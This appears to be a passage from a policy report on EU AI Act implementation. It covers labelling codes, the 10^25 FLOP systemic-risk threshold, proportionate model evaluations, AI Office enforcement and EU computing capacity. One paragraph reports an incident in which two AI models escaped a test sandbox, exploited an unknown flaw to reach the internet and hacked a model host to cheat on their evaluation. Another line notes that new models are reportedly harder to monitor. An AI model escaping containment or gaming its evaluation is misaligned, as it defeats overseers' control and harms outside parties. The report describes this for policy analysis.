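The Commission's June 2026 code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content addresses the problem of incentives more directly. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that the code is voluntary but sets out practical steps for meeting the Act's transparency duties, which also cover AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

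A firm that does not sign the code must still meet the duty to label content. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content* reports that firms choosing another method must be able to show that it protects people equally well. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were still assessing the code in June. Once they approve it, signing will give firms an easier way to satisfy a regulator, which most trust labels could not offer.

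The early response was strong. The European Commission lists 266 signatories and is still adding more. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Few of the schemes in the 2022 study had comparable support, though signing a code is much easier than passing an audit.

The drafting process followed some of RAND Europe's advice. Six independent experts wrote the code, and more than 180 participants contributed, according to the Dutch research institute CWI. The Commission also provides common EU icons for deployers, which should make publishers less likely to invent their own symbols.

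Old disagreements about cost and oversight resurfaced. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reports that industry participants worried about feasibility and the burden of compliance, while academics and civil society groups wanted stronger safeguards. The drafters also discussed possible third-party assessments.

*European AI Roundtable on the AI Act's Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes a December 2025 event held by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, where participants discussed how to avoid "labelling fatigue". People may stop noticing content labels, which only show where an image or text came from, if they appear on everything. This resembles the study's concern about too many schemes, but that concern is about trust labels, which make claims about a product's quality.

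Outside scrutiny remains the harder problem. The Commission planned two task forces for September 2026 in which signatories would share good practice and give feedback on how the measures were working. This would provide some of the evaluation RAND Europe wanted, but it would not be independent because firms would be reporting on their own experience. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) had asked the drafters to make summaries of compliance and testing results public, or at least available to anyone on request, with protection for trade secrets. Without these results, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the marks work.

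## Rules for general-purpose models, and the computing power behind them

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models, known as general-purpose models with systemic risk, to evaluate those models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to check the providers' work. Staff of RAND and RAND Europe have written about which models these rules cover, how much testing a regulator can fairly demand, and whether Europe has enough computing power of its own.

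### Briefing papers for Washington

RAND's briefing papers for US legislators' staff began with general-purpose models, according to insideHPC. A week after the Act entered into force, Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explained in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* what the Act would mean for American developers. Salil Gunashekar, one of the five authors, also worked on RAND Europe's study for Microsoft. A paper on privacy law came out the same day, according to beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Privacy Law*. In November 2024 RAND added the primer on risk-based regulation, which argues that the EU and the US both want safe and trustworthy AI and should learn from each other's experience.

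Smith and colleagues thought large American companies were unlikely to give up their European customers for good. These companies would therefore probably follow the EU's rules whatever Congress did, and EU officials would receive test results that US officials might never see. The paper offers three groups of options for the US:

- have NIST, the US standards institute, work with the AI Office and others on common ways to test models
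- require companies to give the US government whatever they report to the EU, and to give American firms that build on a model the same documentation as European ones
- require companies to report how they manage risks and any serious incidents, especially in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and perhaps to protect their strongest models from theft

Sending the US government copies of the reports companies write for the EU seems the most practical of these options, because the reports would already exist, but it would only work if the government wanted the information. Smith and colleagues compared the Act with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report the results of safety tests but did not require them to run any. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the comparison is out of date on US rules, though less so on the EU's.

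### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Smith and colleagues describe this figure as the definition of high-impact capability, but a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

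Developers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

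6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, but only about a third of the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's order. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same data would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning, so a developer this close to the threshold could still cross it.

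The threshold is convenient because developers can estimate a model's training computation before anyone has tested the model. But training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. Shamir and Negele acknowledged in 2025 that better training methods or new designs could dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop AI. A model could then be as capable as today's largest and still fall below 10^25 FLOP. The threshold also leaves out computation used after release, although some models solve harder problems when given more time.

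A FLOP count also doesn't measure a model's skill at hacking or weaknesses in its containment. The damage in a July 2026 incident depended on both. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on their own evaluation.

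Outsiders also have trouble checking the count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

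The threshold is still a reasonable first filter, as long as the Commission is willing to classify dangerous models that fall below it.

### Ebers's objection

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, criticises the Act more broadly in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the EU's stated rule is that higher risks bring stricter duties. Ebers argues that several main provisions break this rule. In his view, legislators fixed the risk categories in advance instead of judging cases individually, relied on too little evidence and failed to weigh benefits against risks. He also considers the separate category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach. He says the result is too much regulation in some areas and too little in others.

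The technology industry association CCIA Europe paid for Ebers's study. Its press release, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), states that CCIA commissioned the study and describes it as independent. The release is a poor substitute for the paper because it warns of overregulation and unjustified costs but omits the areas where Ebers finds too little regulation. The funding is a reason to check his argument against the law, which is easy to do, but it does not make the argument wrong. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* also accepted a shorter version of the paper.

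He is partly right about general-purpose models, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. But judging each model individually takes evidence, and much of it comes from the evaluations that providers must run once the Act classifies a model as a systemic risk. If regulators had to prove the risk first, a provider could avoid testing by knowing little about its own model. The missing assessment of benefits is also a weaker objection here, because a model's benefits matter much less in deciding whether to test it than in deciding whether to restrict it.

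Ebers supports risk-based regulation and thinks the AI Act can be repaired through guidelines, secondary legislation, standards and codes of practice. According to CCIA, he wants a single method for identifying systemic risks and a threshold based on evidence. Both changes would improve the rules without exempting the largest developers. Another complaint is that some products face two sets of rules. The 2026 amendment partly addressed this by removing machinery from the Act's direct requirements.

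### How much testing is proportionate?

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, the AI Office has to decide how much testing it can demand. EU law requires the demand to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues tried to turn this principle into a method in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a short paper in *Science* that grew out of AI Office workshops.

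Nine of the 22 authors, including both lead authors, list the AI Office as an affiliation. Three authors, Jair Aguirre, Sunishchal Dev and Patricia Paskov, are from RAND and give its headquarters in Santa Monica, California, as their address. None of the authors lists RAND Europe, and RAND files the paper under external publications, so it is not a RAND Europe study. It is not official Commission policy either, because the authors wrote in a personal capacity. It does show how some of the people who work for the regulator think about their task.

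An evaluation has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking whether it is realistic, can detect meaningful changes in performance, relates to the specific risk and follows sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and how far it intrudes on the provider's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

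This example adapts the paper's simplified case study to the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters. Suppose the AI Office fears that criminals could use the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It considers requiring the provider to run BountyBench, which tests a model on hacking tasks in a controlled environment.

BountyBench is probably **suitable**. Its conditions are close to those in which security experts work. Its tasks cover a range of steps in an attack, so a model is less likely to score almost nothing or almost full marks, either of which would be uninformative. It does not cover every kind of cyberattack, but an evaluation can be suitable for one risk without covering them all.

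BountyBench is necessary if the AI Office needs more information than HonestCyberEval can provide and BountyBench is the cheapest way to get it. HonestCyberEval is a cheaper evaluation, but it shows the model the sections of code that contain artificially inserted flaws. Real attackers get no such help, so a good score is only weak evidence of danger. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but appears to cost the most of the three.

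In the balanced case, the AI Office could begin with HonestCyberEval. If the model clearly failed even with the hints, it would be unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and BountyBench would be hard to justify. If the model did well, the case for BountyBench would be much stronger, and CyberGym might follow. The decision would also depend on the provider's size, how it released the model and how confident the AI Office was in its risk estimate.

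This stepwise approach is sensible, but it may save little work on the most advanced models. The signatories of the November letter say that the latest models now have dangerous cyberattack capabilities. Such models would probably do well on an easy screening test, so their providers would still have to run the expensive evaluations.

Mougan and colleagues also do not say how much information makes an evaluation suitable, and they have no agreed way to tell whether two evaluations are equally effective. Their case study contains no costs, staff hours or test scores for any model. They acknowledge these gaps and call for research on them. Until researchers fill them, a provider and the AI Office could accept the whole framework and still disagree about whether to run BountyBench.

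### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has the legal power to pursue such a disagreement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Staffing is the more obvious limit. Stan reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers began. The unit can get help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the outside safety contractors, but it probably can't repeat every test that every provider runs, so it will have to choose which claims to check. Mougan and colleagues mainly discuss the burden on providers, but a small regulator also has reason to start with tests that need few resources.

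In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The letter's signatories want the Commission to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

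### Europe's computing power

Shamir and Negele want the AI Office to also monitor how much computing power Europe has. They made this suggestion in their July 2025 response to the Commission's consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law on data centres and cloud services.

The response has RAND Europe's name in the title, but the authors state that the opinions are theirs alone. They worked within RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and did no original research for it. The response lists the donors who helped fund it, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). RAND says donors have no influence on findings.

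Much of Shamir and Negele's argument depends on the assumptions that demand for computing power will keep following current projections and that the way developers build AI will not change much. They cite research in which the evaluation group METR found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling roughly every seven months. If this continued, they write, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of mental task, could arrive within the decade, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about this. Countries with the most computing power could then use access to it as a bargaining tool.

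Shamir and Negele assume that the EU should stop seeking control over every part of the AI supply chain, from chips to software, and should instead aim for "strategic indispensability". By this they mean having enough important infrastructure on European soil to negotiate for access to chips and advanced models. This assumption is really a conclusion, and they repeat it as their first recommendation. Their main reason is that European data centres would still depend on American chips. But it is not clear that data centres full of those chips would give Europe much leverage over the country that controls them, and they note in the response that US export rules could still apply.

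Its central figure is that the EU had 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, against 74.4% for the US and 14.1% for China. The exact shares are uncertain because the underlying data cover only 10–20% of such machines and overrepresent government ones, but the gap is too large to be explained by poor data alone. Shamir and Negele expected the gap to grow, based on the following comparison.

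| Site | Date | AI chips | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, US | Running in 2025 | More than 200,000 | About €6 billion |
| UAE-US campus | 2030 | 500,000, later up to 2 million | Not specified |
| Leading US site (projection) | 2030 | Up to 2 million | Up to €170 billion |
| One EU AI gigafactory | 2030–2032 | More than 100,000 | About €4 billion |

They conclude that Europe's largest sites could be one-twentieth the size of their rivals. This is a worst case, because it compares the minimum for a European site with the maximum for a rival.

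The Commission planned to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Shamir and Negele objected that many data centres do little AI work and that the EU could triple its capacity and still fall behind. They recommended that the EU instead aim for 10% of global AI computing power by 2028 and 15% by 2030. A relative target is better for judging competitiveness, but meeting it also depends on how much other countries build.

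Reaching a 15% share would also be very demanding. RAND projects that AI data centres worldwide will need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030. Europe's share would be about 49 gigawatts, more than half the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2022. If better algorithms reduce the need for computation, Europe could spend heavily on capacity it does not need. Shamir and Negele reply that Europe will still need computing power to run AI systems, even if training becomes cheaper. That is a good reason to build more, but it does not support 15% in particular, which they based partly on the EU's share of the world economy.

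To speed up construction, they proposed special compute zones in places with plentiful energy, such as France and the Nordic countries. Permits and energy approvals for a data centre in the EU take more than 48 months on average. In the zones, a single authority within EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, would decide within a fixed period such as 120 days. If the authority missed the deadline, projects that met the basic standards would be approved automatically. But planning decisions belong to national and local authorities, so Shamir and Negele suggest that countries could opt in. The guarantee would therefore depend on each government's willingness to give up some control.

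They also wanted strict security for data centres above 50 megawatts, including protection against foreign states stealing AI models. They argued this might make the US more willing to supply advanced chips.

### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) planned a proposal by March 2026, but the proposal arrived on 3 June. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal addresses both a lack of computing capacity and a dependence on cloud and AI providers from outside the EU.

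The proposal resembles RAND Europe's advice on capacity. It would create Data Centre Acceleration Zones, with faster permits and a focus on energy and grid connections. The Commission did not necessarily take the idea from Shamir and Negele, who pointed to similar zones in the UK. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports faster construction but warns that special zones could delay useful projects elsewhere and favour a few large companies. The same objection applies to RAND Europe's version, which would give priority to data centres of at least 50 megawatts.

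On dependence, the Commission put more emphasis on sovereignty than Shamir and Negele had advised. The proposal sets four levels of assurance for cloud services and rules on which services public bodies can buy. Critics disagree about what this would achieve. Peters (2026) gives the view of CCIA, the association that commissioned Ebers's study, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European alternative grow.
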